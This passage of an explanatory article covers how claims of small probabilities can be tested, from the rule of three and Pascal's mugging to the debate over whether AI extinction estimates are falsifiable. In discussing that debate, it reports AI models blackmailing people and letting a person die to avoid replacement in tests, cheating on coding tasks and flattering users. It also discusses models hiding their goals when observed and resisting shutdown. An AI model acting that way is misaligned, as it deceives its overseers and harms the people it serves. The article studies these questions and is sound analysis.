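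Rejecting a hypothesis in this way also doesn't reduce anyone's credence in it to zero. If the stakes are unlimited, a hypothesis that has failed a test can still dominate an expected value calculation, so a fanatic would need to know how much credence was left.

The principle gives an odd result when the claim is that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year. The claim leads us to expect a safe year, so only the catastrophe itself could refute it, by suggesting that the figure was too low.

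### Comparing one hypothesis with another

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that it is a mistake to reject a hypothesis just because it made an observation improbable. If something happens that a theory implies cannot happen, the theory is false, but Sober argues that no similar rule works for probabilities. Suppose a roulette ball has a 1 in 38 chance of landing on double zero, and it does so 100 times in 3,800 spins. This is exactly the expected number, but the probability of that particular sequence of results was about 1 in 10²⁰¹.

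Choosing the result in advance solves the problem with the roulette wheel, but it does not solve another problem, which Sober takes from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet brings an urn, and we want to test the hypothesis that 2% of its balls are white. We draw one ball and it is white, which is improbable if the hypothesis is true. But suppose the only other urn the valet could have brought has 0.0001% white balls. The white ball is then 20,000 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, so it is strong evidence for the hypothesis.

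Sober concludes that evidence of this kind can only favour one hypothesis over another, and that it favours the one that made the evidence more probable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours that hypothesis. He therefore disagrees with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who proposed rejecting any theory on which the probability of life arising on Earth was below about one in 100 billion billion. A theory that gives a lower probability could still be the best available if its rivals give an even lower one.

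Widaman (2023), in *A Note on Statistical Hypothesis Testing*, disputes that the argument from a failed prediction becomes weaker when the prediction is only probable. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, criticises Sober's attempt to define testability by comparing claims, partly because Sober's limits on background assumptions are too weak. With enough freedom to add assumptions, people could make almost any two claims predict different things.

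Shafer has since proposed a way to keep Cournot's idea while avoiding the problem that improbable events happen all the time. A tester makes imaginary bets against a forecaster at the odds implied by the forecaster's probabilities. The tester starts with one dollar, chooses each bet before seeing the result, and never risks more than they have. If they multiply their money by a large factor, they have discredited the forecaster. The choice of bets also implies an alternative hypothesis. Someone who bets on heads, for example, is in effect testing whether the coin is fair or favours heads.

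### Severe tests and the rule of three

A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Before *Challenger*, the Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. These flights were not a severe test of NASA's estimate that the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight. If the risk had been 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, the probability of 24 safe flights would still have been 79%.

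We can calculate how many trials a severe test requires. Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same probability p of ending in failure. The probability that they all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the value of p that would make a perfect record only 5% likely, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

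p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per trial is about 3/n. If the true probability were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. How confident we should be that the true probability is below the bound also depends on how probable different levels of risk seemed beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

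The Shuttle's first 24 flights all succeeded, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the probability of failure per flight. To exclude a risk of one in a million at the same confidence level, we would need about three million trials without a failure. If each trial is a year, this is roughly ten times as long as our species has existed.

Shafer's bets lead to the same conclusion. If a forecaster puts the yearly risk of catastrophe at p, a ticket that pays $1 after a safe year costs 1 − p dollars. Someone who puts all their money into these tickets every year multiplies it by 1/(1 − p) each safe year. They turn one dollar into more than $20 after 29 safe years if the forecaster says 10%, but need about three million safe years if the forecaster says one in a million.

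Natural events can sometimes test a claim of small probability. If cosmic-ray collisions are just as dangerous as the LHC's, the Earth has survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, which gives an upper bound of about 3 in 100,000 on the risk from one programme. Counting collisions across the visible universe would give a far lower bound, provided that astronomers would have noticed the disasters.

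### Ten safe years

The table shows how probable a safe record would be under different yearly risks.

| Yearly risk | Probability of 10 safe years | Probability of 100 safe years | Safe years needed to exclude the risk at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 300 |
| One in a million | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | about 3 million |

Ten years without a catastrophe are about 2.9 times as probable under an annual risk of one in a million as under one of 10%, but only 1.1 times as probable as under one of 1%. They are barely evidence against a one-in-a-million risk, because they are only 1.00001 times as probable if there is no risk.

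Suppose someone claims that the yearly risk is 10%, then lowers the figure to 1% after 29 safe years. To refute the new claim, critics need a record of about 300 safe years, which is longer than any of them will live. If the claimant then says 0.1%, the critics need 3,000 years. A claimant can therefore avoid refutation indefinitely by continuing to lower the number.

Bayes' rule requires people to lower their estimate of a risk after a run of safe years. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the three risks in the table are equally likely to be the true one, so their overall estimate of the yearly risk is 3.7%. That estimate should fall to 1.9% after ten safe years and to 0.27% after a hundred, and they should become less willing to pay for precautions.

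A claimant can avoid that last step by raising the stakes. With eight billion lives at risk, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. But if the claimant counts future generations and says that 10²⁹ lives are at stake, the one-in-a-million chance means 10²³ expected deaths. Nobody could live through enough safe years to make this figure small. A ceiling on utility would limit how far the claimant could raise the stakes, and someone who uses a probability threshold could eventually ignore the risk. Someone who accepts neither can demand a reason for each new figure, but can't rely on the safe years to show that the risk can be ignored.

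The calculations in the table assume a constant risk and independent years. If the risk is rising, a safe record can be misleading. A yearly risk that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year gives an 88% chance of seven safe years, much like a constant yearly risk of 2%. But it reaches 13% in the eighth year and 51% in the tenth. Someone who expects a danger to grow can reasonably dismiss the early safe years, but they should say how fast they expect it to grow, so that later safe years can count against their claim.

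The risks in different years are not independent if they all depend on a single unknown fact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous strangelets exist, and that if they do, a collider will destroy the Earth in its first year. The Earth has a 90% chance of surviving whether the collider runs for one year or a hundred. After the first safe year, we know the collider is harmless, so the other 99 years add no risk.

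### Probabilities too small for any evidence

The opposite mistake is to choose a probability so small that no evidence could raise it. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky considered an answer to the mugger based on an idea of the economist Robin Hanson. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the probability that someone is in that position should shrink as the number grows. If the mugger offers to save N lives, this "leverage penalty" makes the probability about 1/N, so the mugger gains nothing by making a bigger offer.

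In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) in return for five dollars. The person being mugged puts the probability at about one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The person still refuses, because overcoming those odds would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds, and no human brain could take in that much. A brain malfunction would always be a more likely explanation.

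The same person would also have to reject good science. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. If the equations imply that our descendants could number a googolplex, the person must dismiss the equations, however well they fit.

A similar problem can arise with less extreme numbers. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of seeing the same evidence through error or fraud, the likelihood ratio is at most a million. A person who starts with a credence of 10⁻²⁰ would be only about 1% confident after seeing three independent pieces of evidence that strong. If all three could be wrong for the same reason, the person should be even less confident.

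Yudkowsky discusses two responses. One is to keep the leverage penalty and pay anyway. If the hole in the sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion, the probability of saving N lives rises from 1/N to a billion/N, so the expected number of lives saved is a billion. How much the person would pay then depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number of lives promised. But Yudkowsky was uneasy about handing over money while almost certain that it would do no good.

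If someone gives a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁰, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. Yudkowsky thinks they should instead ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks or the original probability was badly wrong, because people whose probabilities are reliable should almost never end up in this situation. He admits that this is not strictly consistent, but thinks it is reasonable for people who can't work out everything their beliefs imply. The mugger also has to produce the evidence, such as a hole in the sky, rather than just ask someone to imagine it.

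Allowing for model error gives a more orthodox version of this answer. If the person thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the argument for a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the claim is true if the argument is flawed, they should start with a probability of 10⁻⁹. The same evidence would then make them about 91% confident. But someone who allowed for model error in this way when considering the mugger's claim would have to pay before seeing any evidence.

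The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken as the most promising way to justify keeping the wallet. The post accepts that this would not rule out every long-shot gamble. Such confidence is also easier to defend when a stranger claims magical powers than when scientists can investigate the danger.

### Falsifiable compared with what?

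Critics of a predicted catastrophe often call the prediction unfalsifiable, as the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* does with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case about AI. People arguing about such predictions on internet forums disagree about what the word means. Some call a theory falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Others apply the term to a pair of theories, which can be tested against each other if they lead us to expect different evidence.

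Suppose three engineers inspect a cracked dam. Ana expects the crack to widen until the dam collapses. Ben expects the crack to stay as it is. Carla expects it to widen but thinks the dam will hold. If the crack widens, that supports Ana's view over Ben's, but not over Carla's, because Ana and Carla both predicted it. People who hold the relational view would say Carla can't dismiss Ana's theory as unfalsifiable, because Ana could say the same about Carla's.

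The other side replies that some pairs of claims are not symmetrical. A collapse tomorrow would contradict the claim that the dam will never collapse, but no finite wait can contradict the claim that it will collapse one day. Defenders of the relational view answer that anyone who expects a collapse one day should give some probability to a collapse tomorrow, so each day the dam stands is slight evidence against that expectation.

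A better objection applies to people who are very confident. If Ana is 99% sure that the dam will collapse because she understands exactly how it is built, she should be able to predict something else before then, such as where the next leak will appear. If she can't, we have a reason to doubt that she understands it so well. This objection is weaker against someone who says that the risk is 5%, or that nobody understands the dam well enough to rule out a collapse. An outcome can also be easier to predict than the steps towards it. For example, anyone can tell that the tide will flatten a sandcastle without knowing which wall will fall first.

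We need the relational view, on which evidence tests a claim against its rivals, for claims about probability. Popper argued that no finite record contradicts such a claim, so if refutation required a contradiction, even "this coin is fair" would be unfalsifiable. The relational view also explains why a one-in-a-million risk is easy to test against a 10% risk and almost impossible to test against no risk. But critics are right to want predictions that could fail, because a correct prediction supports a theory only if its rivals made that result less probable.

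### What survivors can learn

In the debate about colliders, Tegmark and Bostrom objected that even a long safe record might be worthless as evidence about extinction, because nobody could have observed an unsafe one. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom later called the catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past an "anthropic shadow", and argued that it leads people to underestimate such risks. If survivors would see a safe record whatever the risk, the record would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and would give a claimant no reason to lower their estimate.

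Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence. Suppose a doctor tosses a coin to choose between two pills for a sleeping patient. One is harmless, and the other kills 99% of people before they wake. A patient who wakes up should be about 99% confident that they were given the harmless pill, even though they could never have observed their own death.

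Thomas also considers events that might end all life but usually don't. Suppose each has a 10% chance of doing so, and the geological record shows 20 of them in 100 equal periods. We want to know whether the true rate is 20% or 30% per period. Life has a 13.3% chance of surviving all 100 periods at the lower rate and a 4.8% chance at the higher one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 2.8 to 1.

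There is also an effect in the other direction, because worlds with more of these events are less likely to contain survivors, so survivors tend to see fewer events than the true rate would suggest. If we take survival as given and correct for this effect, the 20 events favour the lower rate by only 4.7 to 1. But survival also favours the lower rate, and multiplying the two ratios gives about 13 to 1.

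This is exactly the answer we would get by ignoring survivorship and just counting events. If the rate is r, the probability of seeing 20 events and surviving them all is proportional to

r²⁰ × (1 − r)⁸⁰ × 0.9²⁰

The last term, the chance of surviving 20 events, does not depend on the rate, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Thomas concludes that the historical record is a reliable guide to how often such events happen.

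A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that, in a large enough universe, somebody will survive however dangerous planets are. True, but we also know that our own planet survived, which is more probable if planets are usually safe. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 100,000 on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes, assuming that this risk has stayed roughly constant. The bound does not cover the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century.

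## The dispute over whether AI catastrophe estimates are testable

On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote on X that AI could kill all humans, and he put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger thinks current models pose a low risk. He worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning it.

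Several critics objected more to the number than to the warning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public takes such a figure as an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks but wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without attaching a probability.

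A warning without a numerical probability is harder to check, because "a serious risk" could mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with vague expert predictions by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is the death of all humans.

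Hubinger's claim has a clear outcome and a deadline of September 2036, but survival until then would be very weak evidence about whether 10% was a good estimate. If the estimate is right, people have about a 90% chance of surviving, and if there is no risk at all, their survival is only about 1.1 times as probable.

Other estimates range from below 1% to above 95%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, did not claim the figure was precise, and meant it to show that several fundamental debates about AI remain open. Harford cites much lower figures from a project in which AI systems do the forecasting.

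| Who | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, as Shendruk lists him | more than 95% | AI causes human extinction |
| Irving | about 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| AI forecasters, as Harford reports | less than 5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 |
| The same AI forecasters | less than 0.5% | AI kills about a billion people by 2030 |

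Some researchers avoid choosing a single probability. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) describes a talk in which Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told the audience that the danger was plausible enough to prepare for, whether they put its probability at 5%, 50% or 90%.

### Why a 10% risk is not a mugging

A 10% risk matters even without the enormous stakes that the mugger's argument relies on to offset a tiny probability. It means about 800 million expected deaths among people alive today, without counting future generations. A patient with a 10% chance of dying from an untreated illness would want treatment, and would not need a theory of tiny probabilities to justify it. A 10% probability is a thousand times Buffon's threshold and ten times the highest limit that Jacob Bernoulli suggested for courts.

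A large estimate can have very little support, but doubting it doesn't automatically make the risk negligible. Suppose someone gives Hubinger's figure a 1% chance of being right and otherwise assumes there is no risk. Their overall estimate should be 0.1%, or about eight million expected deaths. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says that lowering the risk by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. He is very uncertain how large the risk is, and gives that as a reason for more people to study it.

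The argument from a 10% chance of AI catastrophe would become a Pascal's mugging if its defenders replaced the 10% with a tiny probability and counted future generations to keep the expected loss large. Someone who defends an estimate of 10% or 50% is not making that argument, and the question is what supports the estimate.

### Three ways to justify a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), two computer scientists argue in detail against governments using such numbers. They do not object to forecasting AI risk as research, or to companies using the forecasts. But they think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They recognise only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and the forecaster's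 own judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by induction from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgement. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but that forecasters could have compared it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

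Past cases can't supply a probability for extinction itself, so nobody can use induction to show that the risk is high or that it is only 0.01%. But an estimate may also depend on smaller claims that people can test, such as how often AI agents ignore restrictions.

Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk by deduction, with some help from induction. They have observed thousands of small impacts and use the relation between size and frequency to work out how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests helps them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and that nobody has a comparable theory for these. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't show whether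 people could control such an AI.

The AI forecasting project that Harford describes also covers a range of disasters, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford notes that people can observe the smaller ones and might learn something from them about the larger ones. This works for asteroids because the same physics governs small and large impacts. But a billion-pound loss from a software failure might have little in common with an AI that resists being shut down, so forecasters would need evidence that the two kinds of event are related.

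The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models in the reasons that forecasters gave, only the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. They also doubt that a good record on other questions would help, since we would not believe someone who was excellent at predicting elections if they announced that aliens would land within a year.

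Their most technical argument is that ordinary scoring can't expose a forecaster who overestimates rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives an event's true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, two common methods of grading forecasts.

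These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and about 100,000 questions are enough with the logarithmic score. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. So people can detect a habit of overestimating rare events if they ask enough of the right questions. But they can't ask 1,000 independent questions about human extinction, and a forecaster who is accurate about rare floods may not be accurate about AI.

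Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rewards high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the risk is one in a million and 10% confident that it is 10%. They can expect the best score by reporting the average, about 1%, although they think the risk is probably far lower. But 1% is also the figure they should use to calculate expected value, and it is too high only if they had no good reason to be 10% confident in the higher risk.

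A better reason to distrust high estimates is that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they set these aside because they think anyone who wants to restrict other people's freedom bears the burden of proof.

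Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader added that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Their view of the burden of proof partly answers this, because it determines who has to justify a restriction. But it is a principle about liberty and gives no evidence that the risk is low.

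Another reader pointed out that the risk depends on what people do about it. Astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. If Hubinger's 10% takes future safety work into account, it differs from a 10% risk that assumes no further safety work. Precautions could prevent a catastrophe and make the second kind of estimate look wrong even if it was correct, so forecasters should state which precautions their estimates assume.

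In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026), an AI safety researcher, shares much of the concern about legitimacy but disagrees strongly about the danger. She compares science to a court that throws out some good evidence because its rules have to work for biased people. She fears that looser rules would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible regulation of AI. But strict rules are slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming human carbon dioxide emissions would cause, perhaps eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that a similar delay with AI would be fatal.

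### The charge that the theory fits any behaviour

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that disaster is nearly certain. They say present training methods would give a superintelligence strange, unintended goals, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize replied with *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They ask what the theory predicts about existing AI systems, rather than for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist.

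Yudkowsky and Soares cite several behaviours as evidence of "alien drives". In tests, models have blackmailed people and chosen to let a person die to avoid being replaced. Other models have cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors reply that blackmail, cheating, flattery and antisemitism are all human faults, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better. They add that such behaviour is rare in ordinary use.

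The two sides compare the theory with different alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast it with the view that AI is easy to make nice, and the list is evidence against that view. The list is much weaker evidence that the drives are alien if human drives would produce the same behaviour. Human drives would not guarantee safety either, because a person with those drives and enough power can do terrible harm.

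The charge that the theory fits any behaviour mainly concerns the good behaviour of current models, which millions of people use every day without catching them plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that language models are "noisy sources of evidence". They argue that companies train a model until it sounds friendly, so its friendliness reveals very little about its goals. Barnett and his co-authors object that the same reasoning would make every act of kindness suspicious. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

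The two cases differ, since nobody has adjusted the colleague's brain until cookies appeared. Still, if seeing a model misbehave should raise a person's credence in Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, then not seeing it misbehave should lower that credence, at least slightly.

Suppose that a model with alien goals behaves badly in 1% of conversations and a model with good goals in 0.1%. One bad conversation then favours alien goals by 10 to 1, while one good conversation favours good goals by only about 1.01 to 1. So Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that a friendly reply is weak evidence. But a thousand independent friendly conversations would favour good goals by more than 8,000 to 1, and they would need to explain why the evidence doesn't accumulate this way. They could argue that a model that hides its goals from one user may hide them from everyone, so a million friendly conversations might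 be hardly stronger evidence than one.

That explanation would be convincing only if somebody could check it independently, such as through tests in which a model doesn't detect that it is being observed. Without such a check, both good and bad behaviour could fit the theory, as the critics say.

Barnett and his co-authors also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models or how easily companies could make them behave in a friendly way. Yudkowsky has made at least one prediction with a date. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". This failure is a reason to trust his confidence less, but Shariatmadari adds that a serial predictor of doom can still be right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, however, says in *If Anyone Builds It,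 Everyone Dies*, a blog post on the book, that Yudkowsky and Soares saw further ahead than he did and that he should update his views accordingly.

Another reply is that Yudkowsky and Soares might be right about a superintelligence even if they cannot say how next year's models will behave, just as someone can predict that the tide will flatten a sandcastle without predicting each step. This answers the demand for a detailed timetable, but it does not give us a reason to believe the predicted outcome. We can predict what the tide will do because people have watched it flatten many sandcastles, but nobody has a record of contests between humanity and superintelligences.

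Yudkowsky and Soares support their endpoint with a chain of claims instead. With colleagues at MIRI, they set these out separately in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025):

1. AI can go far beyond human ability.
2. A superintelligence would very probably pursue goals.
3. Those goals would very probably be wrong.
4. Building such an AI would be lethally dangerous.

People can look for evidence on each claim. For the first, Bensinger and colleagues point to Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. That is good evidence that AI need not stop at human level in a game, but it is not evidence about an AI's goals. To be 95% confident in all four claims, a person would have to be nearly 99% confident in each, given the ones before it. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares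 leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

The two sides disagree most about whether tests on weaker systems can help. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, though the ideas have to work on the first attempt in the second. Barnett and his co-authors see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, when people could notice problems and correct them. People could do this only if systems at that stage showed the faults that would matter later, but a system that expected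 to lose a fight might behave well until it expected to win.

### Rival frameworks and the same record

The February 2026 post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* offers an explanation of why evidence doesn't settle such disputes. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the same evidence, lead to roughly the same figure, as they do for an asteroid impact. According to the post, the probability of catastrophe from AI is not canonical.

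Its main example contrasts Nick Bostrom with Yudkowsky. Bostrom has compared building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die anyway if nothing changes. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which the superintelligence is an approaching asteroid and a cult reasons as Bostrom does. The post treats such frameworks as programming languages in which people write their theories. Under the formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability. A theory of doom might be short in Yudkowsky's language but ten bits longer in Bostrom's, which would make it about a thousand times less probable in Bostrom's before anyone looked at the evidence.

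Evidence normally removes such differences. But the post argues that it can't if a theory on which AI ends in disaster and a theory on which it ends well predict the same record, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1.

To see the effect, suppose that the dangerous theory gives an 80% chance of catastrophe and the safe theory gives 1%. One person starts out 90% confident in the dangerous theory, and the other 10% confident. Their overall estimates of the risk are

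(0.9 × 80%) + (0.1 × 1%) ≈ 72%

(0.1 × 80%) + (0.9 × 1%) ≈ 9%

If years of observation favour the dangerous theory by a ratio of only 1.1, the estimates become 73% and 10%. Adding moderate theories does not necessarily narrow the gap, because a change of framework can make a group of high-risk theories simpler and a group of low-risk theories more complicated. According to the post, however, the starting odds can't be very far apart if it takes only a few bits to translate one framework's concepts into the other's, so people can't choose any number they like.

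People with different frameworks can also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. Suppose a new model discovers many unknown security flaws in software. Someone with Yudkowsky's view might conclude that AI is getting ahead of our ability to control it, and raise their estimate. Someone with the other view might see a warning that will make governments act in time, and lower theirs. If many events have this effect, more evidence can move their estimates further apart. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 could prompt the same disagreement.

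The critic who raised the case of the aliens and the Moon-sized meteor thought people could likewise learn about AI from what they already know of algorithms, economics and geopolitics. The post's author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens understand gravity and disagree at most about the numbers to put into the calculation, but replied that with AI, people dispute the mechanism itself. No amount of evidence can help people choose between two theories that predict the same evidence.

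The author's reply is correct about any two theories that make the same predictions, but such pairs are easy to construct. Someone could propose that the meteor will obey gravity until the day before impact and then swerve. That theory fits every measurement so far as well as ordinary physics does. The aliens reject it because the swerve is an unsupported complication, and nobody has a framework in which it looks simple. So the difficulty with AI can't come only from different theories fitting the same record. People must also disagree, with no obvious error on either side, about which theory needs the extra complication.

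The best-known rival views also seem unlikely to predict the same record. Yudkowsky and Soares state that the misbehaviour of current models fits their theory "in sharp contrast" with the view that AI is easy to make nice. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers another rival view, which compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. People who hold these views could well expect different things of the next few years. The likelihood ratio stays near 1 only if nobody works out what those things are, or if everyone adjusts their theory after each surprise.

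The post raises a second problem, about what counts as the catastrophe. Some people define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite record could confirm this, because humanity might still recover later. Any practical test must produce a result after a limited time, so it will misclassify some futures. People who choose different tests may therefore be estimating the probabilities of different events. Hubinger avoided this problem by talking about the death of all humans within ten years.

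### Precursors agreed beforehand

As a remedy, the post proposes that rivals agree on precursors, observable events that should come before a catastrophe if a given account of the danger is right. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of computing resources illegally and without human direction. The rivals must agree beforehand both that such an event would have to precede any catastrophe and on whether it would raise or lower the estimated risk. Otherwise, one side could call the event the first step towards disaster and the other could call it a useful warning.

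Suppose two rivals agree on three such events, with a deadline for each. They think each event has a 60% chance of happening by its deadline if the dangerous theory is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong, and that the three are independent given either theory. Each event that happens in time then favours the dangerous theory by 6 to 1, while each that doesn't favours the safe theory by 2.25 to 1.

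| | Worried person's confidence in the dangerous theory | Sceptic's confidence in the dangerous theory |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% |
| If all three events happen | 99.9% | 96% |
| If none of them happens | 44% | 1% |

Three events would be enough to change the sceptic's mind completely, and if they didn't happen, the worried person would be less than half convinced. Both can keep their starting views, as long as they agree on the two probabilities for each event and stick to them afterwards.

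That agreement may be hard to reach. Yudkowsky could deny that an AI would need to steal computing resources, since it might buy them legally or hide the theft. A worried person could then treat the absence of thefts as almost no evidence. Discounting a negative result may be reasonable for some tests. Henry quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, as hopeful that such work can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". A worried person who says this only after a test finds no misalignment is protecting their theory from the test. They could say it beforehand, but they would then have to accept that they will be harder to persuade that AI is safe.

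In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for suitable questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters. They drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views about AI risk, and estimated how much people would learn from each answer about whether AI will cause human extinction. This is partial progress, because two people can both find a question informative and still disagree about which answer is the worrying one.

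Even Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the economy, because people can check them, but they warn that the wording matters. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy. A precursor has a similar weakness if it is defined so narrowly that it could happen without bringing a catastrophe any closer.

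The time available also limits which precursors are useful. Irving expects the main disagreements about AI to last until it is too late to change course, so he wants governments to pause development now. Cotra is more hopeful, because fast progress constantly gives researchers new systems to test and might help scientists agree sooner than they did on tobacco or the climate. The two sides need to find precursors that should appear while people can still stop the system, because their agreement will come too late if the first precursor they both accept is an AI that nobody can shut down.

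## What forecasting tournaments can test

Two people who disagree about AI catastrophe may never find a precursor they both accept, but researchers can still ask them to forecast other events and compare their records. Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities from many people and score them once the outcomes are known. Since 2022, researchers have also used tournaments to study forecasts of human extinction, although nobody could score those forecasts if extinction occurred.

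### How scores treat small probabilities

Tournaments usually use the Brier score or the logarithmic score. In the versions described here, lower scores are better. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(x), where x is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

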